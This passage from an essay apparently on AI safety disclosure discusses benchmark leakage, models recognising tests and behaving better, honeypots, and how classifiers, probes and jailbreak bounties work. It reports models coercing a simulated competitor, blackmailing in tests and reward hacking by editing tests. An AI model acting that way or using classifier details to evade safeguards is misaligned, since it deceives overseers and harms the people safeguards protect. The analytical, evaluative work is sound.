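The same arithmetic is more worrying for a safety test. If half the test has leaked, a model that refuses every leaked request but only 90% of unfamiliar harmful ones will refuse 95% of the test. Its developer would think it fails on unfamiliar requests half as often as it does.

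MLE-bench, a public test that OpenAI built from past machine-learning competitions, is probably a real case of leaked solutions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) lists scores of 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, 40.7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.8 for Meta's own Muse Spark. Meta's staff read the transcripts and noted that the two leading models seemed to recall winning solutions in some of the competitions. Meta had an obvious interest in finding this, and it did not estimate how much the leak raised the scores, so some or most of the gap may be genuine.

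Models that can search the web can look up the answers even if they haven't memorized them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-level questions.

### Recognizing the test and training for it

A model that recognizes a test of behaviour may behave better than it would with real users, even if it doesn't know any answers. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had tested before. Meta then found evidence that this recognition changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities. The three were mainly outside evaluations with public materials, and Meta thought the public materials might have contributed. This is suggestive, but three cases are few, and the outside tests may have differed from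 Meta's own in other ways.

Secrecy has limits, because a model can notice that a scenario is artificial even if it has never seen it before. For the January version of Petri, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also made the temptations less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

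A developer can also train to the test, deliberately or not, by giving the model practice on situations like those in the test. Hiding the questions from the public doesn't prevent this, because the developer still has them. It has to keep them from its own training teams or write the test after training has finished. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training and how its honeypot evaluation, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to training. Readers need to know this because a good result on a familiar kind of honeypot is weaker evidence of how the model will behave on unfamiliar ones.

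### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Another problem is that tests of biological, chemical or cyber capability can contain dangerous information. To test whether a model can fix a failed step in making a pathogen, an evaluator needs a description of the failure and a correct answer to mark against, and that answer is expert advice on making a pathogen. A hard cyber test may likewise include a working attack on real software.

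Scores can be sensitive too. Meta names the competing models in its results on general biology and chemistry tests, but for "bottlenecks", the difficult steps in a chemical or biological attack, it compares Muse Spark with open-weight models that it calls only A, B and C. On biological threats, model A scored 56.3, above Muse Spark's 50.0, while the other two scored below 30. Meta probably left out the names because anyone could download model A, and an attacker could use the scores to decide which model to choose.

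Companies can still publish tests that are neither dangerous nor easy to spoil, or publish a test and accept that it will become less useful over time. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Google produced a checked version, SimpleQA Verified, which Anthropic and Meta have both used on their own models. Google DeepMind went further than most by publishing some of its tests for dangerous capabilities and sharing resources to reproduce part of them, according to *AI labs can boost external safety research*. Anthropic runs SimpleQA Verified alongside 100Q-Hard, an internal set of questions, so that it can compare Claude with other companies' models on the public set and use the private one to check that a high public score isn't just the result of a leak.

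### A published method with private scenarios

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 show what outsiders can repeat when a company publishes its method but keeps its test scenarios private. In the model's system card, its report on the tests, Anthropic explained that its internal audit has the same basic design as Petri 2.0 but uses about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. It ran each scenario twice, once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor and once with Mythos Preview itself. The card defines about forty measures, from cooperation with fraud to warmth, and reports improvement on nearly all the safety-related ones. Anthropic kept the internal scenarios private so that they would not leak into future models' training data and teach those models to recognize the tests.

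An outsider could download Petri 2.0, read all its scenarios and run them on any publicly accessible model. Anthropic used it to compare Mythos Preview with other developers' models, with 362 conversations per model and judges from three companies. Other researchers could therefore check the other models' scores, but they could not exactly reproduce the score for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had tested a significantly earlier version of it.

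Outsiders could not rerun the internal audit or check whether its scenarios were a fair selection. Publishing the scenarios would not have been enough, because some of the tests used copies of Anthropic's internal code and began from real user sessions, and the company could hardly release either.

These private resources make the tests more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a Petri auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score for how hard the resulting transcripts were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so an outsider with less realistic materials might have reached much the same conclusion about cheating.

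### Checking a private test

When a company writes the scenarios, runs them and marks the results, nobody else can tell whether it dropped unflattering results or made a mistake. Users can find and report errors in a public test, as Generality Labs asks them to, but only the owner's staff can check a private one. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude models were marking themselves generously and found none, but readers can't check that finding either.

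People usually reply that someone other than the developer can hold the questions. An independent body writes a test, publishes the method and a few sample items, runs the hidden items on each company's model and reports the scores. Companies then can't train on the hidden items or choose which ones count, and the public doesn't receive dangerous material. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It publishes some of the puzzles and keeps the rest hidden. Independent evaluators who work inside AI companies could do something similar with a company's own tests.

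Outside testers have found things that developers' own tests missed. Andon Labs had an early version of Mythos Preview compete against two older Claude models in a simulated vending-machine business. Mythos Preview turned one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate its prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. Anthropic published the finding and called it valuable because its own testing of such long, competitive situations was limited. It also said it regretted that it couldn't give Andon the final model.

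An outside tester therefore still depends on the company for access, and using that access can expose the test. If a model runs on the company's servers, every hidden question passes through them, and the tester must rely on the company's promise not to keep the questions or train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the puzzles it runs on commercial models "semi-private" for this reason, and has a separate set that it does not send to those models.

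## How safety classifiers are built and what disclosure costs

A company can explain how its safety classifier works without sharing the material inside it, as it can with an evaluation. Anthropic has described its classifiers in enough detail to show which parts another company could use and which would help an attacker.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic calls the written policy behind its classifiers a constitution. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The chemical-weapons constitution from Sharma and colleagues forbids content about obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits topics ranging from baking to fireworks. The permitted list keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless questions about chemistry.

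A version of Claude that was never trained to refuse harmful requests then writes example questions and answers for every category. The researchers remove accidental refusals, translate and reword the rest, and generate new attacks in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. Labelling is mostly automatic, because the researchers already know which rule each example illustrates.

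After training on these examples, the classifier that watches Claude's answers updates its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases.

When the score crosses a threshold, the system may end the answer or, in newer products, pass the request to a weaker model. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many test attacks as possible while keeping false alarms on public chat records below fixed limits. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over the traffic afterwards. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff manually vet customers who have a legitimate need to work without the filter.

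The 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues puts a much cheaper check, called a probe, in front of the classifier. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b**

Here the x's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's open-weight models, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high, a full classifier processes the whole exchange, and the system blends the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full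 classifier.

The table shows how the system changed. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The 1% figure for computation comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computation | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | High | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more |
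| January 2025 version | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks; Claude alone blocked 14% |
| January 2026 version | 0.05% | About 1% | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, with different questions and different protected models, so the last column is only a rough comparison. The 0.38-point increase is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. Paid testing can also miss jailbreaks. For a system between the last two in the table, testers in the reward programme found no jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

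### How much caution costs

A low average block rate doesn't show how often biologists are blocked. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger biological and hacking abilities, and initially blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked requests went to a weaker Claude model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Yet more than 95% of sessions had no switch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

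Anthropic knew that many of these requests were harmless. It blocks some probably safe requests as what it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. A company with a less capable model, or more tolerance for risk, would choose a smaller margin.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution with advice from internal and external experts, used it to make new training data, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. In September, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported that some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the company's users had wanted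 to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. According to Anthropic's system card, the safeguards on the new Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Which parts another company could use

The constitution is probably the easiest part to reuse. The chemical-weapons version takes its lists of controlled substances from an international treaty, and a nerve agent is equally dangerous whichever chatbot describes it. Careful wording is also valuable, since Anthropic's August rewrite removed most of the biology switches. Anthropic announced that result but did not publish the new rules. A rival with those rules could skip some of the expert consultation, but it would still have to adapt them to its own customers, because a company that serves drug researchers needs different exceptions from one that helps with homework.

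Training examples are just text, so any company could use them, but the labels would be less dependable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a constitution with a middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to weapons. If one company blocks advanced virology and another allows it for universities, the same example needs a different label at each. Labels for obvious cases, such as cake recipes and nerve agents, would work at either company.

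A classifier that only reads text could guard a rival's model, but to share it, Anthropic would have to be willing to hand over a version of Claude. Anthropic's own classifiers often guard a different Claude model from the one they were built from.

A probe's weights probably would not work at all in another model, because each model arranges its activations differently. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for models from four families and found almost no overlap in the directions they used. The similarity was below 0.02 for every pair, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Four models are a small sample, and the paper treats the result as suggestive.

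The idea of using probes has already spread between rivals, however. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team tested a probe design from earlier work led by Cunningham and found that existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so they developed new designs. Their findings informed safeguards that now run in Gemini, and by offering the paper as a case study for other developers, they shared production safety work directly with competitors.

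The same study shows why the data would be harder to share, and perhaps less useful. Some of Google's harmless examples came from real user traffic with personal details removed. A classifier trained on the short questions one company's users send may fail for another company's customers who paste in whole documents, even if both companies forbid the same things.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

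Suppose two companies install the same classifier. It catches 95% of harmful requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). At Company A, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 at Company B.

| Per million requests | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
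| Share of flags that are correct | About 9% | About 49% |

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

**share of flags that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))**

Reviewers at Company A would see more than ten false alarms for every real case, while those at Company B would see about one. To match Company B, Company A would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. It could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging requests, but the classifier would then miss more harmful ones. It could also send flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier, as Anthropic does, or accept the false alarms because a weaker model still answers the user.

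So far the example assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same at both companies, which is optimistic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but a company with many chemists among its customers might see a rate above it. Another company would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

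### What red-team data contains

Some red-team records contain a grading guide as well as the attacker's messages, the model's reply and a label. Anthropic's researchers compile their guides from the answers of a model without safeguards, listing technical details that a fully helpful answer would include, so each guide summarizes the dangerous answer. Records that come from monitoring a product instead of from paid testers also contain a customer's words.

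These records are valuable for training. When Anthropic observes a new attack, it can have a model write many similar ones and train the classifier on them. The company found that this works well against attacks of the same kind but less well against others. The quality of the examples matters more than the quantity. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model. The most useful records for training are therefore records of successful attacks.

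Companies also need records for testing. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. Publishing such records would spoil them as a test, just as leaking an evaluation's questions spoils the evaluation.

An attacker could copy the published prompts or read the replies. Retraining the classifier can make a prompt stop working, but it can't withdraw a published reply that explains part of a weapon. The prompts may also work on other companies' models, so a company that publishes them can create work for its rivals.

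Anthropic treats publicizing jailbreaks as a danger in itself. In its 2025 safeguards report, it called publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat it considered. In June 2026 it began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies. One of the four criteria in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is how easily someone could obtain the technique, and a technique already widely known online scores high. By that criterion, publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would make each of them more severe.

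### Should a safeguard survive publication?

Keeping a safeguard's design secret can make it harder to evade, because someone who knows what it checks can concentrate on what it misses. But computer security experts have long objected to relying on such secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system, as long as the key stayed secret. Designs tend to leak eventually, and a public design lets outside experts find mistakes before an enemy does. Modern encryption follows this advice. Anyone can read the standard methods, and a user whose key leaks can choose a new one.

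Anthropic's experience suggests that the advice works fairly well when applied to a classifier's method. The company told its first invited testers how the system was built, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. This was an easy test, because the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. In February 2025, after publishing the method, Anthropic challenged the public to beat a newer version and left the classifier unchanged for a week. Participants held more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

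Those participants had an automatic grader that told them when they were succeeding, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic made none of the repairs it would have made to a real product. Knowing the method did not make the classifier easy to beat. The result is much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing the weights, because participants could only test the classifier through Anthropic's servers, where the company could watch them.

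A classifier has no equivalent of a key, and the closest thing to changing one is retraining. Anthropic's safeguards report estimates that the company can often adjust a classifier to fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days. Deeper problems may take weeks or months. A classifier retrained on mostly the same data will also probably repeat many of the old mistakes, whereas a new key makes everything an attacker learned about the old one useless.

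Fixing a safeguard can also have side effects. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The episode shows the value of outside testing, but it is weak evidence for publishing a classifier's design, because Amazon's researchers worked by prompting the model.

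A company could use gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, and keep only its policy private, but a secret policy is a poor substitute for a key. Keys are secure because they are random, whereas anyone can guess most of what a policy on nerve agents forbids.

Anthropic briefly hid a safeguard in Fable 5. At launch, the model gave less effective help with requests related to building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic could release a hidden one sooner and make it narrower, with very few false alarms.

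Secrecy let Anthropic release a filter that was not ready for attackers to study, the kind of reliance on secrecy that Kerckhoffs warned against. It also let the company interfere with fewer legitimate requests, at least for a while. But users could not know whether a poor answer was Claude's best effort, which is why Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research on open-weight models needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. A company could do most of what the paper recommends and still keep its production classifier private. The paper also points out that anyone who downloads a model can switch off an external filter. Keeping the filter secret therefore protects only the versions that companies host themselves. So a developer such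 as Meta, which publishes model weights, loses less by releasing a classifier than Anthropic, which does not.

### The cost of each disclosure

The word "classifier" covers several things a company might disclose, and they have very different costs.

| Disclosure | What a rival gains | What an attacker gains | How far the company can repair the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A design, but no data or testing | A general idea of what the system checks | Mostly, by retraining or adding other defences |
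| Policy | Expert drafting | The location of the company's limits | Partly, by moving the limits |
| Red-team data | Ready-made training and test examples | Working attacks and dangerous answers | It can block the attacks but not recall the answers |
| Weights | A nearly finished classifier | Unlimited practice out of the company's sight | Only by replacing the classifier |

Anthropic's publications roughly follow this order. The company discloses the method most fully and the production weights not at all. Its 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 also omits details of the weapons scenarios the company worries about, to avoid "inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse".

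The most dangerous disclosures are also the most useful to competitors, which makes it hard to identify a developer's motive for withholding them. Anthropic acknowledges that the public version of its safeguards report omits both proprietary information and information that could help attackers. Readers can't tell which reason accounts for a particular gap.

Whether a company shares its harmless training examples would be a better test of its motive. A large set of ordinary questions about medicine, cooking and school chemistry could help a rival reduce false alarms, and would tell an attacker almost nothing if the questions were far from the boundary of what the classifier blocks. Anthropic paid contractors for such questions, so sharing them need not compromise customers' privacy. A company that withheld such a set would more likely be protecting its investment than its safeguards.

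## The competitive value of safety work

A developer invests little in a set of harmless questions about cooking compared with the tests, training methods and classifiers it builds around them. If it gives these tools away, it may lose an advantage customers would have paid for. The term "safety hoarding" comes from a 2025 essay, *On closed-door AI safety research*, which applies it to companies that delay publishing their research as well as those that withhold it entirely. The essay excludes jailbreaks and weaknesses in safeguards because companies have sound reasons to keep those private.

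The essayist was confident that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why, and thought benign reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort, researchers are under pressure to release the next model, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Safety teams are also small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

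Lack of time can't fully explain why developers share infrastructure code more often than safety tooling. Engineers also have to clean up a kernel before releasing it, and they find the time to do so when the company expects something back.

### What a company could lose

The essay calls safety and reliability important selling points, especially for corporate customers. A bank buying a chatbot for its customers, for instance, would pay more for a model that doesn't invent account rules or leak personal data. If the supplier publishes how it achieved this, other suppliers can match it.

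One reader of the essay, writing as a customer, objected that this holds only for everyday failures. An AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including other suppliers' customers, so a customer has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes catastrophe slightly less likely. The reader compared this to companies caring too little about their greenhouse gas emissions. The essayist replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks is a warning sign of something worse, but it also raises the customer's bill. If the reader is mostly right, companies have the weakest commercial reason to withhold research on the worst risks.

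Possible future regulation is another reason to withhold safety tooling. If a government required developers to prove that their models resist certain attacks, a company that could already do so would keep selling while its rivals caught up. Publishing the technique beforehand would shorten that lead. However, such a law may never pass, and rivals may work out the technique themselves.

Companies may also keep quiet about problems they haven't solved. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essayist that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Publishing a solution can also be awkward if it is too expensive to use, because people may ask why the company isn't using it.

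Anthropic's experience shows the risk. After it published tests in which Claude blackmailed people or contacted the authorities about users, another reader of the essay saw many news articles vilifying Claude and thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Someone else replied that Anthropic had seemed to present reporting users as a desirable feature. However, the system card listed such behaviour among "more concerning extremes". Whoever was to blame for the misunderstanding, a company's communications staff could reasonably conclude that it would have been easier not to publish the results.

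### When a safety method improves the product

Some safety research also makes models more useful, so a company that publishes it helps rivals build better products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers intended this as an alignment technique, a way to make a model behave as people want. It also made chatbots commercially successful, and that success led to more research on making models capable.

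OpenAI published the method anyway, in a 2022 paper. By the time of *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 study by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, the paper had about 13,000 citations. But it came out months before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had far less business to protect, so it is weak evidence of what the company would publish now.

A model hacks its reward when it earns a good score by cheating, for instance by editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. A reliable way to prevent this would make a coding assistant both safer and easier to sell. A company might keep such a method private because it doesn't want to speed up AI development in general, or because it wants the better assistant for itself. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the lack of a published paper.

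A reader of the essay suspected that companies would also rather not publish work on scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check. But *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count, found 164 papers on the subject at three major conferences since 2019, and 457 on alignment training. However, only about a quarter of all the safety papers had a confirmed link to a safety organization or funder that the count tracked, including the big AI companies, so most of this research probably came from elsewhere.

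### A rule for sharing safety tools

Infrastructure code can repay its publisher by increasing demand for a complement. A safety tool can repay its publisher by preventing an accident at a rival that would have hurt the whole industry. On purely commercial grounds, a company should share the tool when

**d(S − D) > L + R**

Here d is how much the tool lowers the rival's yearly chance of a serious incident. S is what such an incident would cost the sharer through lost public trust and new regulation, and D is what the sharer would gain from customers who leave the rival. L is the profit the sharer loses because its lead in safety shrinks, and R is the cost of preparing the tool for release.

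The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a tool would cut a rival's yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 3%, so d is 0.02. An incident would cost the sharer $500 million and bring it $200 million in new business, so the expected gain from sharing is 0.02 × $300 million, or $6 million. If sharing costs $11 million ($8 million for the lost lead and $3 million for the release), the company should keep the tool to itself. If an incident would instead cost the sharer $1.5 billion, perhaps because governments would restrict every developer, the expected gain is $26 million and the company should share. Sharing breaks even when S is $750 million.

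Whether S is larger than D matters more than the exact figures. When a chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy, customers blame one supplier and may move to another, so D could easily be larger than S. A company would then profit from its rival's failures, so it would lose by helping to prevent them even if sharing cost nothing. When a model helps someone make a pathogen, the public and legislators are likely to blame the whole industry, and S could be enormous. Companies should therefore be more willing to share protections against disasters than tools that make products more reliable. Attackers would also most want to study the disaster protections, which is a reason to share them privately.

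The rule leaves out altruism, since harm to people in an incident counts only if it costs the company money. In the first example, a company that valued preventing an incident at more than $250 million for the victims' sake would share the tool. The rule also treats sharing as a single transaction, although the same few companies deal with one another year after year. Sharing the tool would also be worthwhile if it led a rival to offer one of its own worth more than $5 million.

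Other omissions make sharing look better than it is. The rule leaves out legal risk and the possibility that a public release may help attackers. A rival might respond to a better safeguard by releasing a riskier model, which would shrink d. If the tool works only with its owner's model, as an activation probe does, d is close to zero. Nobody can measure d precisely, since serious incidents are rare and have many causes. A manager who can quantify the lost lead but only guess at the benefit of sharing will probably withhold the tool.

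### Crash data and self-driving cars

When developers withhold safety classifiers, it is hard to tell whether their motives are commercial or related to security. These motives are easier to separate with self-driving cars. A recording of a car nearly hitting a cyclist is little help to an attacker, so companies that won't share it must have a reason other than security.

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues conducted interviews in 2023 with twelve people who work with such recordings, each at a different organization. Six worked in the conventional car industry and six in specialized self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations.

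The participants all agreed that sharing would be useful. One described the waste of so many cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over". Privacy didn't seem to be the main obstacle, since most participants already blurred people's faces. The researchers suggested that companies might be using privacy as an excuse.

The participants were more worried about what competitors could learn. The choice and labelling of recordings can show how a company defines danger, how its machine learning works and where its cars fail. For example, one participant's team had realized that a cyclist or motorcyclist hit by a car would probably end up lying on the ground, so it used a person lying on the ground as a sign of that kind of collision. A competitor with the labels would get the idea for free. The labels are also expensive: another participant's employer had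 600 to 700 people producing them. (Some participants also feared that the data could raise questions of legal liability.)

The study has limits. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and acknowledge that this may have favoured people more willing to talk. The interviews reflect a Western viewpoint, and the researchers didn't observe the companies at work. Most participants were engineers and researchers, who may not know why executives or lawyers turn down a release. The interviews also took place in a bad year for the industry, with layoffs at Waymo, which may have made companies more protective than usual.

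The comparison with AI developers is imperfect too. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that car buyers already demand safety and that a self-driving company must demonstrate safety before putting its cars on the road. Safety knowledge is therefore close to being that company's product. A chatbot company can sell a model with known flaws, so its safety knowledge is probably worth less commercially. But the point about labels carries over well, because a company's red-team data also shows how it defines harm and where its model fails.

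The essay's older examples, General Motors' faulty ignition switch and the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, are less helpful. In both cases, a company left a known defect in its cars, but neither company was keeping a remedy from its competitors.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes the rules, which included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and a requirement for multiple approvals.

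The six-month embargo on strategic papers is better evidence of a commercial motive than a low number of papers would be. Lack of time might explain why nobody writes a paper, but it doesn't explain why a finished one has to wait. Still, the embargo isn't specific to safety work, and it only delays publication.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, DeepMind held back both work that showed Google's models performing badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that only wanted to look safer than its rivals would have published the work on OpenAI.

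Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, made a similar complaint under his own name when he left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he had published only by forcing his way through the process. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and kept the details private.

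DeepMind has still continued to publish important safety work. It released a long paper on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI in the same month as the *Financial Times* report, and in 2026 Kramár and colleagues described the research behind Gemini's production probes. But Google's priorities may still be shifting. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had been reassigned within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

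The companies' written policies allow commercial secrecy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety frameworks of the largest developers. Under DeepMind's framework, disclosure to outside organizations other than governments "may be considered" to promote shared learning. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its tests and safeguards but may remove proprietary details, and Meta may remove trade secrets from its safety reports. None of these provisions requires a company to give a rival a working tool.

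### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic report

Current and former OpenAI employees disagree about how open the company is with its safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of their work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, thought OpenAI did publish most of its research relevant to the risk that AI could destroy humanity, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, remembered pushback against several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until the company disbanded it, said the team had mostly been free to publish.

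These accounts may all be accurate. French-Owen saw mostly practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, which is closer to safety tooling than the long-term research Gao described. Engineers who work on production filters may have less reason to write papers than researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. At least two employees left over this, and one wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was acting more or less as OpenAI's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that OpenAI denied suppressing research and told *WIRED* it had expanded its economic work. The dispute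 fits the idea that companies avoid publishing bad news about their products, but it has little bearing on whether they keep useful tools from rivals.

Two Anthropic staff members, whom the essayist didn't name, described their own employer's policy as more open. In late 2023 a prominent employee told the essayist that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other, a leading researcher, later said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. This researcher, who had to make that choice, was giving the same lack-of-time explanation described earlier.

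### Counting safety publications

If companies were withholding more safety work, they would presumably publish less of it. At least three counts are relevant, but they measured different things.

| Count | What it counted | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | All generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025, adjusted for each company's share of the authors | 969 | 64 | 62 |
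| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026, with at least one author from the company | 107 | 74 | 51 |
| Finke | All research listed on the company's website up to 2025 | 233 | 59 | 86 |

Strauss and colleagues found 383 papers on safety and reliability from five companies, making up 16% of the companies' generative AI research, compared with 12% at six leading American universities. They also saw signs that published research of all kinds fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. Only four papers in their whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the subject closest to production safety classifiers.

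In the conference count, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and 199 of them dealt with safeguards. A language model classified the papers based on their titles and abstracts. The count leaves out blog posts, reports and papers that appeared only online, where AI companies publish much of their safety work.

In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify the companies' publications based on their titles. The share devoted to safety had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic blog with many safety posts, so at least part of the measured decline at Anthropic may be an error.

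Another commenter pointed out that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, so outsiders can't tell what share of their total work concerns safety, however carefully they count. The commenter thought many companies were still good about publishing even commercially useful safety work. If so, the usual contrast is reversed for research papers, with companies publishing safety findings more readily than methods for making models more capable.

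A gap in a company's published safety research doesn't prove that the company is withholding work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed safety research from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI and analysed the companies' incentives. It found few or no papers on several subjects that the companies had little commercial reason to study. They may have no unpublished work on those subjects.

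### What publishing earns

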